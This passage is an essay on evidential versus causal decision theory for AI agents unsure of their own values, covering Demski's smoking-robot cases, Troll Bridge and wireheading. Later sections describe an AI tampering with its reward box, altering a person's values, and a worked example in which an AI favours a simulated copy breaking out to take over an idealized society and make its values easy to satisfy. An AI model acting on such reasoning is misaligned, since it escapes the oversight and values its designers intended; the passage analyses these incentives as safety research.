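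Pettigrew leaves open whether his agents should follow causal or evidential decision theory, because his argument doesn't depend on it. In Aneri's case, joining the police causes her values to change, so both theories take the change into account. But suppose that the training had no effect on anyone's values, and that people who were going to become more conformist anyway were more likely to join. If Aneri's decision told her something about herself that she didn't already know, an evidential theorist would count it as a reason to join that joining indicates she will come to like the work. A causal theorist would tell her to use the same estimate of how likely she is to become more conformist when evaluating both jobs.

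## Robots that act on desires they cannot inspect

A drone that understands its own calculation learns nothing about its values from the route it picks, unless someone has predicted the choice. It could learn more from its choice if its values shaped the decision but it had no way to observe them. The researcher Abram Demski adapted an older puzzle about smoking into a decision problem about agents like this.

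### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

In *Smoking Lesion*, Academian supposes that smoking is harmless and is correlated with lung cancer only because a genetic lesion tends to cause both. The problem is whether you should smoke, given that you would enjoy it.

To put figures on it, assume that smoking is worth 10, that cancer costs 100, and that the lesion always leads to cancer. If 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion, the evidential calculation runs:

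Smoking: 10 − 0.6 × 100 = −50
Not smoking: −0.2 × 100 = −20

So an evidential agent doesn't smoke. A causal agent assigns the lesion the same probability p whether or not it smokes. Its expected utility is then 10 − 100p if it smokes and −100p if it doesn't, so it smokes whatever p is.

In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box can at least point out that they end up richer. Demski (2017) says in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* that this reply is unavailable in the smoking lesion problem, which has made that problem a more popular argument for CDT on LessWrong.

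Defenders of EDT answer that the lesion has to make people smoke somehow. Suppose it gives them a craving, and that 60% of people with the craving have the lesion, whether or not they give in. An evidential agent that has noticed its craving scores smoking at 10 − 60 = −50 and abstaining at −60, so it smokes. The craving has already told the agent everything that smoking could tell it about the lesion:

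P(lesion | craving, smoking) = P(lesion | craving)

The craving "screens off" the evidence the act would provide, to use the term from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Philosophers call this reply the tickle defence because it assumes that the agent can feel whatever is pushing it towards the act.

Some hidden causes produce no craving. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has a substitute for the craving in its knowledge of its own beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a metatickle. His argument, set out in Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), assumes that a hidden cause can affect a rational agent's choice only by affecting its beliefs and desires. If the agent knows these, its choice gives it no further evidence about the cause. By this argument, even an evidential agent should take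 both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Huttegger thinks the biggest gap in the argument is the lack of an explanation for the agent's self-knowledge. One answer is that the agent gains it by deliberating. The agent starts with some probability of taking each act, and these probabilities are evidence about the state of the world. That evidence changes the expected utilities, which change what the agent expects to do, and the cycle repeats. With each round, the agent's beliefs take in more of the evidence, so its final choice provides less new evidence. Huttegger finds plausible models in which EDT and CDT end up agreeing, and says that they conflict only when the agent expects not to be fully effective.

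*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1988) discusses a case of this sort from van Fraassen. Two prisoners think alike, but either might decide to confess and then stay silent by mistake, or decide to stay silent and then confess by mistake. Their mistakes are correlated. A prisoner who knows all his beliefs and desires still can't predict his mistakes, so his act remains evidence of what his partner does. He could avoid the problem by evaluating his *decision* instead of his act, as the drone with the faulty steering had to.

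David Lewis made a simpler objection, that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires. A theory of rational choice should give them good advice too, but the tickle defence doesn't apply to them.

Demski had a different complaint, that the smoking lesion problem makes inconsistent assumptions. It assumes that people with the lesion smoke more. But if everyone follows EDT and the figures are as above, nobody chooses to smoke, with or without the lesion, so their choices can't produce the correlation. A good test of EDT needs a population of EDT agents whose choices produce the correlation.

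### The hunter's list

Demski's robots have two parts. An epistemic module holds the robot's probabilities and, if the robot uses CDT, its beliefs about causes. A decision module combines these with the robot's utility function to calculate the value of each act. The epistemic module has no direct access to the utility function. It can't read the robot's source code or observe the decision module at work, so the robot feels no tickle and can learn about the utility function it acts on only from its own behavior.

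There are equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10. The others, here called non-lovers, value it at −1 because cigarettes cost money. Both types value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every one of them, whether or not it smokes. The robots know all this, but they haven't seen the list. The payoffs are:

| | If destroyed | If not destroyed |
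|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Non-lover smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Non-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |

The hunter destroys every smoke-lover and spares every non-lover, but the robots need all eight entries because they don't know which type they are. When a smoke-lover considers the possibility that it is a non-lover and will survive, its decision module still values smoking at 10.

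A causal smoke-lover assigns destruction a probability of 0.5 whether or not it smokes. Smoking is then worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40 and abstaining is worth −50, so the robot smokes. It would smoke at any other probability too, because smoking is always worth 10 more to a smoke-lover. A causal non-lover values smoking at −51 and abstaining at −50, so it abstains.

An evidential robot needs to know how likely destruction is *given* that it smokes, which depends on how often each type smokes. Demski assumes that every robot explores, or occasionally acts at random, so both types smoke with at least a tiny probability ε.

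Suppose first that robots smoke only when exploring. Smoking is then no evidence of a robot's type, so a smoke-lover scores smoking at −40, as a causal robot would, and abstaining at −50. Smoke-lovers would therefore start smoking on purpose. Now suppose that all smoke-lovers smoke on purpose. A robot that smokes is then almost certainly a smoke-lover, and one that abstains almost certainly isn't, so a smoke-lover scores smoking at about −90 and abstaining at about 0. Smoke-lovers would stop smoking, so neither pattern can last.

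A stable pattern lies in between. Let smoke-lovers smoke at k times the exploration rate, while non-lovers smoke only when exploring. With equal numbers of each type:

P(destroyed | smokes) = kε / (kε + ε) = k / (k + 1)

Nearly all robots of both types abstain, so P(destroyed | abstains) stays very close to 0.5, and abstaining is worth −50. For a smoke-lover, smoking is worth 10 − 100 × k / (k + 1). The two options are worth the same when k / (k + 1) = 0.6, which gives k = 1.5.

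So if non-lovers smoke on one occasion in a thousand, smoke-lovers smoke on 1.5 in a thousand. If smoke-lovers smoked more often, smoking would be worth less than −50 to them and they would cut back. If they smoked less often, it would be worth more than −50 and they would smoke more. Demski suggests that slight noise in the robots' calculations would produce the right mixture. Non-lovers have no reason to smoke, because smoking is worth −1 − 60 = −61 to them.

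A commenter worked out the equilibrium for other populations and checked it with a simulation. If a fraction n of the robots are smoke-lovers, and n is below 0.9, the formula is:

k = 1 + 1 / (9n − 10n²)

With 80% smoke-lovers, k is 2.25, so smoke-lovers still hardly ever smoke. Above 90%, they begin to smoke often. If they smoked only at the exploration rate, abstaining would be worth less than −90, whereas smoking is worth at least −90 to a smoke-lover, even if it makes destruction certain. With 95% smoke-lovers, they smoke about 53% of the time.

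In the original population, the hunter destroys every smoke-lover, whether the robot follows causal or evidential decision theory. A causal smoke-lover smokes first and ends up with −90, while an evidential one almost always ends up with −100. Non-lovers get about 0 under either theory, so this time the causal robots do better.

Demski argues that updateless choice, which means following the policy that would have looked best before any observations, doesn't help either. It can help an agent that has learned something it would have done better to ignore, but these robots have made no such observation. A newly built smoke-lover already has a decision module that values smoking at 10 and an epistemic module that doesn't know this, so if it uses EDT to choose a policy at that moment, it faces the same calculation.

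One commenter thought the robots might escape by replacing themselves with causal robots that could consult their true utility function. A reply pointed out that non-lovers would not want this. A non-lover doesn't know its own type, so it would worry that its replacement might smoke, which it values at −1. It would prefer to write a dislike of smoking into the replacement, but that would reveal its type. The commenter agreed.

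### A robot that should smoke only if it is doomed

Johannes Treutlein, who suggested that an agent unsure of its utility function should average over the candidates, replied with a case in which the same kind of robot poses a problem for CDT. His robots don't care whether the hunter destroys them. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10, but the robot later falls ill and loses 100 unless the hunter destroys it first. For a non-lover, smoking is worth −100 whatever happens. Abstaining is worth 0 to both kinds of robot.

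With equal numbers of both types, a smoke-lover calculates the value of smoking as follows:

Causal: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40
Evidential: about 1 × 10 + 0 × (−90) = 10

The evidential robot reasons that a robot that doesn't love smoking would have no reason to smoke, whatever probabilities it assigned. So if it decides to smoke, it must be a smoke-lover, and the hunter will destroy it before it falls ill. It therefore smokes and gets 10, while the causal robot abstains and gets 0, even though the hunter will destroy it too.

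Treutlein's figure for the evidential robot assumes that smoke-lovers smoke on purpose. If every robot smoked only when exploring, smoking would not be evidence of a robot's type, and an evidential smoke-lover would value smoking at −40, as a causal one does. An evidential smoke-lover prefers smoking only if a robot that smokes is more than 90% likely to be a smoke-lover, which requires smoke-lovers to smoke more than nine times as often as non-lovers. Evidential robots can therefore keep smoking or keep abstaining indefinitely, depending on which they already do.

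The philosopher Andy Egan had already used the original smoking lesion to argue against CDT. According to the forum post *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, he claims that one can systematically turn any counterexample to EDT into a counterexample to CDT.

A commenter defended the causal robot by retelling Treutlein's case as a story about a magic sword. Some people in a kingdom are good and some are evil, and they don't necessarily know which they are. If a good person takes the sword, it guides her to heroic deeds. If an evil person takes it, it makes her itch terribly for the rest of her life. A good person values the heroic deeds at 10. As in Treutlein's case, she values the outcome in which she turns out to be evil at −90. Leaving the sword alone is worth 0.

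If a good person has no idea what she is like and most people in the kingdom are evil, leaving the sword seems sensible, and CDT recommends it. On these payoffs, CDT recommends taking the sword only if more than 90% of people are good. The commenter adds that a real person might get a warm feeling when she imagined using the sword and could infer from this that she was good, but the robots don't have this extra information.

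The warm feeling is a tickle. Treutlein's robot gets the same information from its own decision, and the dispute is about whether it may use this information while deciding. In the sword case, doing so looks reckless. But if all good people in the kingdom took the sword and all evil people left it, nobody would itch and every good person would gain 10. In a kingdom divided equally between good and evil, causal agents would all leave the sword.

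Demski later gave an example in which ignoring the information seems plainly wrong. An absent-minded football fan always forgets which team he supports. He knows that when he buys team merchandise on impulse, he almost always picks his own team's. He would love a mug with his team's badge and hate one with any other. He is standing in front of mugs for several teams and has to decide whether to buy one.

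Suppose there are four teams, a mug for the buyer's favorite team is worth 10 to him, any other mug is worth −10, and his impulse purchases match his favorite team 90% of the time. If he is a causal agent, he treats his favorite team as something that influences his choice but can't be changed by it. Each mug then has a 25% chance of being the right one, so its expected value is 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5, and he buys nothing. If he is an evidential agent, he expects whichever mug he buys to be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so he buys one.

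Demski adds a tiny bonus to the calculated value of anything from the favorite team. Without it, the example might seem to have the same flaw as the smoking lesion, since a fan who calculated expected utilities would have no impulse to follow. The evidential fan finds all four mugs equally good, so the bonus breaks the tie toward the favorite team's mug. The causal fan gets the same bonus, but it is too small to make up for −5.

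Demski concludes that EDT mistakenly treats the evidence an agent gets from its choice as influence, while CDT rightly rejects the influence but also ignores the evidence. He wanted a rule that would let an agent learn from its choice without assuming it could change what it learned about.

### Comparing an act with its alternative

Demski's first attempt was the gain rule, which applies when there are two possible acts. The agent supposes that it has chosen an act and updates its beliefs on this. It then asks how much better that act is than the alternative, using the same updated beliefs for both:

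Gain(a) = E(U | a) − E(U | a, do(b))

Here b is the alternative, and do(b) means that the agent does b without taking this as further evidence about anything b doesn't cause. The agent picks the act with the larger gain.

For the original smoke-lover, choosing to smoke may be bad news about the hunter, but this lowers both terms of the formula by the same amount. Smoking has a gain of 10 and abstaining has a gain of −10, so the robot smokes, as Demski wanted.

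He thought that the rule also worked for Treutlein's smoke-lover. Choosing to smoke shows that the robot is doomed, so smoking has a gain of 10 − 0 = 10, and Demski put the gain from abstaining at 0. Treutlein corrected this. If P is the probability that a robot is a smoke-lover given that it abstains, the gain from abstaining is:

0 − (P × 10 + (1 − P) × (−90)) = 90 − 100P

The gain from abstaining is more than 10 whenever P is below 0.8. With equal numbers of both types, P is at most 0.5 in the equilibria Treutlein considers, so the gain is at least 40 and the robot abstains. A robot that abstains has good reason to think that smoking would have been a disaster, and under the rule, avoiding that disaster counts as a large gain. Demski accepted that the rule did less than he had hoped.

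Wedgwood's *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* had proposed a very similar theory. It subtracts a benchmark from an act's value in each state of the world, then averages the differences using the states' probabilities given the act. When there are two acts, the benchmark is the midpoint of their values in each state, so an act's score is half its gain and the two rules always choose the same act. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, taking both boxes scores $500 and taking one scores −$500.

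Wedgwood uses a benchmark because the agent can't control whether it is in a good state or a bad one, so only differences between acts within the same state should matter. For the drone with the sealed file, this removes the motive for the detour. Flying direct is worth 1 more than the detour under either candidate utility function, so its gain is 1, however strongly the route is correlated with the file. Adding a constant to one candidate makes no difference, because the constant cancels out within each state.

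The theory is harder to apply to more than two acts. The obvious benchmark is the average value of all available acts, but Wedgwood shows that this lets absurd acts affect the choice between sensible ones. In his example, you must take one of two boxes from a reliable predictor. If she predicted Left, Left contains $100 and Right $120. If she predicted Right, Left contains $1,000 and Right $500. Measured against the average of the two boxes, Left scores −$10 and Right −$250, so you should take Left. But you could also do countless terrible things, such as giving all your money to the politician you most despise. Including enough of these makes the benchmark nearly the same in both states. The rule then compares $100 with $500, as EDT does, and picks Right.

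The same thing happens with the football mugs, even without absurd options. The fan's five options, buying one of the four mugs or buying nothing, have an average value of −4 whichever team is the favorite. Against this benchmark, buying a mug scores 12 and buying nothing scores 4, so the fan buys a mug. This seems to be the right result, but the rule reaches it only because the benchmark is the same in every state, which turns the rule into EDT.

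### Choosing what one would still choose

Demski's next proposal was causal-evidential decision theory. An agent may choose an act only if that act still has the best expected effects once the agent takes into account that it has chosen it:

chosen act = the act a with the highest E(U | chosen act, do(a))

The chosen act appears on both sides, so the agent can't calculate the answer directly and has to look for an act that passes its own test. Demski borrowed the idea from correlated equilibrium, a game theory concept in which each player receives outside advice on what to do and no player has a reason to ignore it.

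The original smoke-lover has only one such act, which is smoking. If you told it that it was going to smoke, it would be certain of destruction but would still prefer smoking (−90) to abstaining (−100). If you told it that it was going to abstain, it would change its mind, because smoking would still be worth 10 more. A non-lover would abstain whatever you told it.

Treutlein's smoke-lover has two choices that it still wants to make after learning that it will make them. If it learns that it will smoke, it infers that it is a smoke-lover and is happy to smoke for a payoff of 10. If it learns that it will abstain, it remains unsure of its type, finds smoking too dangerous and is happy to abstain. The fan has even more such choices. If he learns that he will buy a particular mug, he thinks it is probably the right one and doesn't want to swap it. If he learns that he will buy nothing, every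 mug looks like a bad bet, so he is happy to buy nothing.

The table compares the four rules on these cases and on Egan's Psychopath Button, which Wedgwood uses to argue against CDT. In that case, you would like to kill all psychopaths, unless you are one yourself. Pressing a button would kill them all, but you are almost certain that only a psychopath would press it. Pressing is worth 10 if you aren't a psychopath and −100 if you are, and not pressing is worth 0.

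| Case | CDT | EDT | Gain rule | Causal-evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demski's smoke-lover | Smoke | Almost always abstain | Smoke | Smoke |
| Treutlein's smoke-lover | Abstain | Smoke, if other smoke-lovers do | Abstain | Either |
| Football mugs | Buy nothing | Buy a mug | Not defined | Any mug, or nothing |
| Psychopath Button | Press, if you start out confident you aren't a psychopath | Don't press | Don't press | Neither passes |

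Causal-evidential decision theory always permits the act that Demski considers right in his own and Treutlein's examples, but it often permits others as well, and he doesn't know how the agent should choose among them. Picking the one with the highest expected utility might repeat EDT's mistake, because the agent could favor an act that hides bad news about itself. Picking the one with the largest gain isn't clearly right either. Demski warns that a bad choice can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, as it does for a fan who never buys a mug because he never expects to.

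Demski gets the right result for the fan only by assuming that whatever process picks among the acts picks the right team's mug. If the fan picked a mug by a method unconnected with his favorite team, such as taking the leftmost one, buying it would no longer be evidence that it was the right mug. The value of buying it would fall to −5, and the act would no longer pass the test.

The Psychopath Button has the opposite problem. If you learn that you will press, you want not to, and if you learn that you won't, you think you are safe and want to press. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had proposed a test much like Demski's, called ratifiability. Wedgwood objects that not pressing fails this test even though it is obviously rational.

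Armendt also rejects ratifiability, but as a defender of CDT. In an example from Eells and William Harper, a reliable predictor has forecast whether you will choose act C. The payoffs are:

| | Predictor forecast C | Predictor didn't forecast C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Only B passes the test, because you would prefer B if you learned that you would choose A, and you would prefer A if you learned that you would choose C. But suppose you initially think there is a 40% chance that the predictor forecast C. Then A and B are each worth 2.6 and C is worth 2.8, so CDT recommends C. Armendt thinks this is correct. In his view, you should use anything you learn by watching yourself deliberate, but you should then apply CDT to your new beliefs, without a separate test.

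### How much depends on the robots' design

A smoke-lover that abstains scores every outcome by the smoke-loving function. It would like to be a non-lover only because the hunter spares non-lovers, not because a non-lover's values are easier to satisfy. Unlike the drone, the robots therefore don't need a common scale for comparing utility functions. Abstaining gives them evidence about a fact that is correlated with their values.

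That evidence is real but weak. The robots' 60% comes from their own behavior, whereas the 80% and 20% figures for the drone could not be true of a drone that acted on them. The evidence persists because a robot's utility function influences its actions and the robot can't inspect that function. But the robots try to avoid bad news, which keeps the evidence just strong enough to cancel out the pleasure of smoking.

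Treutlein argues that the design is inconsistent. An evidential smoke-lover is unsure of its type when it calculates probabilities but uses its actual type when it calculates utilities, so its choice contains information about its utility function. If it averaged over both utility functions instead, as he recommends, all robots would calculate −45.5 for smoking and −50 for abstaining. They would all smoke, so smoking would give no information about a robot's utility function. In Treutlein's own case, averaging gives −45 for smoking and 0 for abstaining, so they would all abstain. A value learner that follows Dewey's rule already averages this way, so the robots' behavior doesn't show how such a learner would act.

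Another repair is to give the epistemic module access to the utility function, which restores the tickle defence. A smoke-lover then knows that the hunter will destroy it. Smoking gives it −90 rather than −100 in Demski's case and 10 rather than 0 in Treutlein's, so it smokes in both cases whether it follows EDT or CDT.

Demski admits that his robots are badly designed, but says they are a realistic extrapolation of AI systems at the time he was writing and not a particularly bad model of one way people fail to know their own values. He also suspects that some kinds of self-ignorance are harder to avoid. For example, a cosmic ray could change the result of a computer's calculation without the computer detecting it. But this isn't a clear argument for CDT. An agent that finds itself choosing something bizarre ought to suspect a malfunction and shut down, and CDT might discard the evidence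 that should make the agent suspicious.

A commenter on Demski's post tried to find an example that didn't need a bad design. An agent can attempt a mission that is worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails, and initially gives success a probability of 50%. At a cost of 10, it can do a calculation that will change this probability to either 1% or 99%. Doing the calculation first, and attempting the mission only if the result is good, is worth:

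0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000) − 10 = 34.5

Attempting the mission without the calculation is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450. The commenter argued that an evidential agent would still be tempted to skip the calculation. If agents like it always did the calculation first, attempting the mission would be a sign of a good result, so an attempt would seem to be worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89.

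The reply was that EDT does not make this mistake, because the agent considers everything it knows, including that it hasn't done the calculation yet. Agents like it attempt the mission without calculating only when exploring, and those attempts go badly on average. The commenter conceded having confused acting with computing in the example, and now thought it showed roughly how badly designed an agent must be before EDT and CDT recommend different actions.

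## Agents whose own reasoning helps settle what they value

Demski's robots could learn about their values from their own behavior because he had denied them access to their utility functions. An agent with access can be just as uncertain if its utility function is hard to calculate, as with the program whose choice between paperclips and staples depends on a distant digit of π. Similarly, an agent built to do whatever a certain person would judge best might know everything about her preferences and still be unable to work out what she would judge best.

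In 2017, Demski argued that this kind of uncertainty could give an agent acausal control over its values. The argument came largely from a conversation with another researcher, Scott Garrabrant. One calculation produces the agent's decision, and another determines what its utility function recommends. If the two are related, the decision can be evidence about the utility function, even when the agent already knows every relevant fact about the world.

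### How one calculation can control another

The forum post *Controlling Constant Programs* uses Vladimir Slepnev's model of Newcomb's problem to show how an agent could control a program that takes no input, even though such a program always returns the same output.

In the model, a world program calculates the agent's winnings. It runs the agent's program to get the agent's choice, puts 1,000,000 in the second box only if the agent doesn't take both boxes, and adds up whatever the agent takes. The world program returns 1,000,000 if the agent's program returns "one box" and 1,000 if it returns "both".

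Each program has only one possible output, but the agent doesn't know its own until it has finished deliberating. In the meantime, it can infer what the world program would return for each output it considers. An agent that decides on this basis has logical control over the world program. The world program could even contain a differently written program instead of the agent's own, as long as the agent can prove that the two give the same output.

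Suppose that a program like this calculates a utility function instead of winnings. The function is easy to satisfy if the agent's program returns "interfere" and demanding if it returns "refrain". An agent that took this logical link into account would interfere.

Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem would reject this reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask in *Embedded Agency* whether a robot should act as if it controlled a second robot with the same code and experiences. They answer that it depends on where you draw the boundary around yourself.

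### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

Demski distinguishes two problems of wireheading. In the easy problem, designers have a fixed utility function and know how to estimate it from the agent's sensor data. Suppose they put this calculation in a box that sends the agent a reward of 5 when a room is tidy and 0 when it isn't. An agent that maximizes reward will alter the box to send 100 if it can.

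The solution is to have the agent use the current box to judge possible futures. A future in which the agent has altered the box and left the room untidy then scores 0. Dewey called this design an observation-utility maximizer. Demski and Garrabrant note that an advanced reward maximizer will keep working against other safeguards, such as a box that punishes tampering, but that switching to Dewey's design removes the problem.

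Demski compares the difference between the two agents to the difference between mentioning a phrase and using it. The first agent maximizes whatever "the function in the box" turns out to be, while the second maximizes the function that is in the box.

In the hard problem, designers can't build the box. They may want the agent to satisfy a person whose values they can't write down, so they have to refer to those values indirectly. But an agent that correctly identifies the person as the source of value might still change her to make her easier to satisfy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. Uncertainty about the utility function doesn't obviously help, because it is unclear how designers should set it up. Demski knows of no design change that would make the hard problem disappear, as one does for the easy problem.

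Logical uncertainty can turn the easy problem into the hard one. An observation-utility maximizer can use its utility function to judge a future only if it can finish the calculation. If the calculation is too long, the agent has to estimate the result from the evidence it has, much as it would have to estimate what a person wanted. That evidence may include its own decisions, so the agent might prefer an act because choosing it suggests that the utility function will be easy to satisfy.

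This also weakens the claim in *Value learners & wireheading* that a value learner is immune to ordinary wireheading. The agent doesn't need to tamper with the calculation of its values if its own decision is one of the steps.

### The idealized society

Demski's example is an AI whose utility function is whatever an imaginary human society, deliberating under ideal conditions, would decide is best. The AI can't simulate a whole society, so it has to reason about what the society would decide. It reaches the following conclusions:

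1. The society works out that it is a thought experiment, and that its purpose is to make decisions about the real world.
2. To understand the real world better, the society builds a simulation of it.
3. The real world contains the AI, so the simulation contains an exact copy of the AI.
4. The copy can break out of the simulation and take full control of the society's decisions. Demski assumes this for the sake of argument.
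5. If the copy does so, it can make the society endorse values that are as easy as possible to satisfy.
6. The copy decides as the real AI does. If the real AI decides in favor of taking over, the society will endorse easy values, and these will be the real AI's values too.

The copy influences the society causally, because its acts change what the society decides within the imagined world. The real AI cannot causally affect the society, which nobody ever needs to run. The society's definition already settles its verdict, just as the definition of π settles its digits. The real AI's influence is purely logical, because its decision and the copy's are results of the same calculation.

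The society's verdict could be corrupt even if the real AI had no control over it. If the AI's program takes over whenever it can, the copy will take over for ordinary causal reasons, and the real AI will correctly conclude that the society endorses easy values. Logical control gives the real AI another reason to decide in favor of taking over.

The AI may also be unable to tell whether it is the original or the copy, since the copy in a perfect simulation sees what the original sees, at least until it finds a way out. A causal agent that thinks it might be the copy could have a reason to look for a way out, because its actions might affect the society directly.

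### How strong the link must be

Demski gives no figures, so suppose the AI can reach a utility of 0.6 under the verdict the society would give if left alone, and 1 under the easy values. Trying to take over lowers its utility by 0.02 under either verdict, because the real AI wastes effort looking for a way out of a simulation it isn't in. Suppose also that the copy is imperfect and has only a 0.6 probability of making the same choice as the AI, and that an attempt to take over succeeds half the time.

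If the AI interferes, the probability of a takeover is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If it refrains, the probability is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The evidential calculation is then:

Interfering: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.02 = 0.70
Refraining: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

An evidential AI interferes, even though the copy matches its choice only slightly more often than chance. It interferes whenever its choice changes the probability of a takeover by more than 0.02 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.05. With an exact copy, an attempt would need only a 5% chance of success. But the actual chance may be far lower, since the society would have to build the simulation, include the AI in it and leave a way out.

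The figures also depend on a common scale for the two verdicts. The drone's designers had to supply one, but a copy that fully controls the society could make it choose the numbers as well as the values.

The society's verdict depends on how the AI's calculation comes out, so self-knowledge does not remove the link here, although it did for the drone with the sealed file. The AI can know its own code and desires completely and still not know what it will decide until it has done the calculation. The case is like the one in which overseers predicted the drone's route, except that the prediction is now part of the definition of the utility function.

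The AI's choices could be evidence about its own goals even if the society only predicted its behavior and never ran a copy of it. Suppose the society studies the AI's program and would give it modest goals if it expected the AI to be careless, but ambitious goals if it expected the AI to be careful. If the AI could satisfy the modest goals more fully, it would have an evidential reason to be careless, even without a breakout.

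However, logical uncertainty alone does not give an agent acausal control over its utility function. The program that makes paperclips or staples learns nothing about the digit of π from its own decision, because the calculation of π does not depend on that decision.

### An agent that seems to control its own logic

Demski also reports a case from Sam Eisenstat in which an agent reasons as if it could control whether its own logic is consistent. The case involves neither a copy of the agent nor a society that studies the agent. In *Troll Bridge*, the agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying is worth 0. If the agent crosses and its logic is inconsistent, a troll will blow up the bridge, for a utility of −10.

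The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It looks for proofs of what each act would be worth, and chooses the act with the highest utility it can prove. If PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can't prove that the bridge is safe. But it can prove that crossing would be a disaster. Let D be the statement "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10". The proof runs:

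1. Suppose that PA proves D and the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent chooses the act with the highest utility it can prove, so PA must also have proved that crossing is worth more than −10.
3. PA can check that the agent crosses by working through its program. It therefore proves two different utilities for what the agent does, which makes it inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10, as D states.
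5. PA has now proved that if D is provable, D is true. By Löb's theorem, whenever PA proves this about a statement, it also proves the statement itself. So PA proves D.

The agent therefore stays where it is. This is a reasonable choice for an agent that relies only on proofs, since it can't prove that crossing is safe. But its certainty that the bridge would explode seems wrong, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which presents an earlier form of the example, calls such reasoning "causally backwards". The reasoning starts from the act and infers what must have happened in the proof search that caused it.

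In another version, an evidential agent uses probabilities and follows a rule that it crosses if it is ever certain that it won't. This ensures that it can always calculate probabilities given that it crosses. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. If the agent thought crossing carried a 1% chance of an explosion, it should value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But it concludes from a similar proof that crossing is worth −10, so it doesn't cross. It would make the same choice even if the explosion had a utility of only −0.000001.

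One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent agent can do. The reply was that you can't assess a chess move by assuming that only a mad player would make it. You might then avoid the move only because it looks mad, even though your avoiding it is the only reason it looks that way.

Another critic objected that the proof for the probabilistic agent assumes the agent already believes everything that follows from its axioms. *Troll Bridge* describes a learning agent without this ability, which might cross safely for a long time before it finds the proof and stops crossing. But the post leaves out the proof for this agent, and Demski has questioned whether the problem can arise in a well-designed agent.

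The exploding bridge example works equally well for uncertainty about values. Suppose the agent's correct utility function is u₁ if PA is consistent and u₂ if it isn't. Both give 0 for staying, but u₁ gives 10 for crossing and u₂ gives −10. The payoffs are the same as before, so the same proof applies, and the agent refuses to cross because crossing would show that u₂ was correct.

This reasoning can deter the agent from an act, but it doesn't help the agent obtain values that are easier to satisfy. Crossing reveals an inconsistency only if the agent crosses despite a proof that crossing is bad. Suppose u₂ gave 10 for crossing and u₁ gave −10. An agent that proved crossing was good and then crossed would be behaving normally, so its crossing would not be evidence that PA was inconsistent.

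### Defining the link away

Designers could try to define the utility function so that it doesn't depend on what the agent decides. For the idealized society, they could stipulate that nobody discovers the society is a thought experiment, or that nobody simulates the AI. The stipulation would also have to exclude predictions of the AI's behavior, and a society that couldn't consider what the AI would do might give it poor instructions. Demski would rather not have the AI's good behavior depend on assumptions about what people do, and proposes instead that the AI ignore any influence its acts have on its estimate of its utility function.

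The counterfactual method of Armstrong and colleagues doesn't remove the link either. Even if nobody had turned the agent on, people might still have studied or simulated its program before writing the utility function in the envelope. The agent's decision would then be evidence about what the envelope would have contained.

The link disappears if the agent can fully calculate its utility function before it makes any decisions, because it is then certain of its values and no later choice can be evidence about them. However, designers refer to idealized societies and human judgment because they don't know how to write down a simpler function that captures what they want.

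### Whether trained systems aim at reward

A commenter on Demski's post objected that both problems of wireheading rest on a misunderstanding of reinforcement learning. Rewards change how a system makes decisions, but the system need not come to want reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* illustrates the difference with a "reward optimizer" that would reliably choose a reward without eating pizza over eating pizza without a reward. The commenter thought that skilful training with human feedback could give a system good values directly, without an elaborate philosophical framework.

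Demski agreed that the definition of a reinforcement learner doesn't imply that it seeks control of its rewards. He worried that rewards can't discourage a system from doing so. A system that accurately models where its rewards come from will predict them at least as well as an equally competent system with any other model, so the rewards will never count against the accurate model. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* reaches a similar conclusion. If people send a reward to show that something in the world has satisfied them, the agent may infer that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that inference.

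The commenter replied that the timing of rewards matters too. If a system came to care about making diamonds before it knew anything about its training, later rewards might hardly change its values. Demski disagreed, though with low confidence. He suspected that the order of the evidence makes little difference in deep neural networks, because all the hypotheses are present in some form from the beginning. The commenter thought this claim was too broad, because a system that cared about diamonds could discover how its training worked and immediately switch off its own learning, so that later rewards couldn't change its values.

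The pizza essay limits its claim to training methods that adjust a system's behavior directly, without giving it a model of its environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* includes the reply that even these methods may produce a system that has learned to plan, and that this system may aim at reward.

The AI in Demski's example judges possible futures by its utility function and receives no rewards, so it can have a motive to influence the society's verdict whichever side is right about reinforcement learning. But the example assumes that the AI calculates expected utility from an explicit definition of its values, and a system trained by rewards may contain no such definition.

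## Ways to remove the incentive and what each gives up

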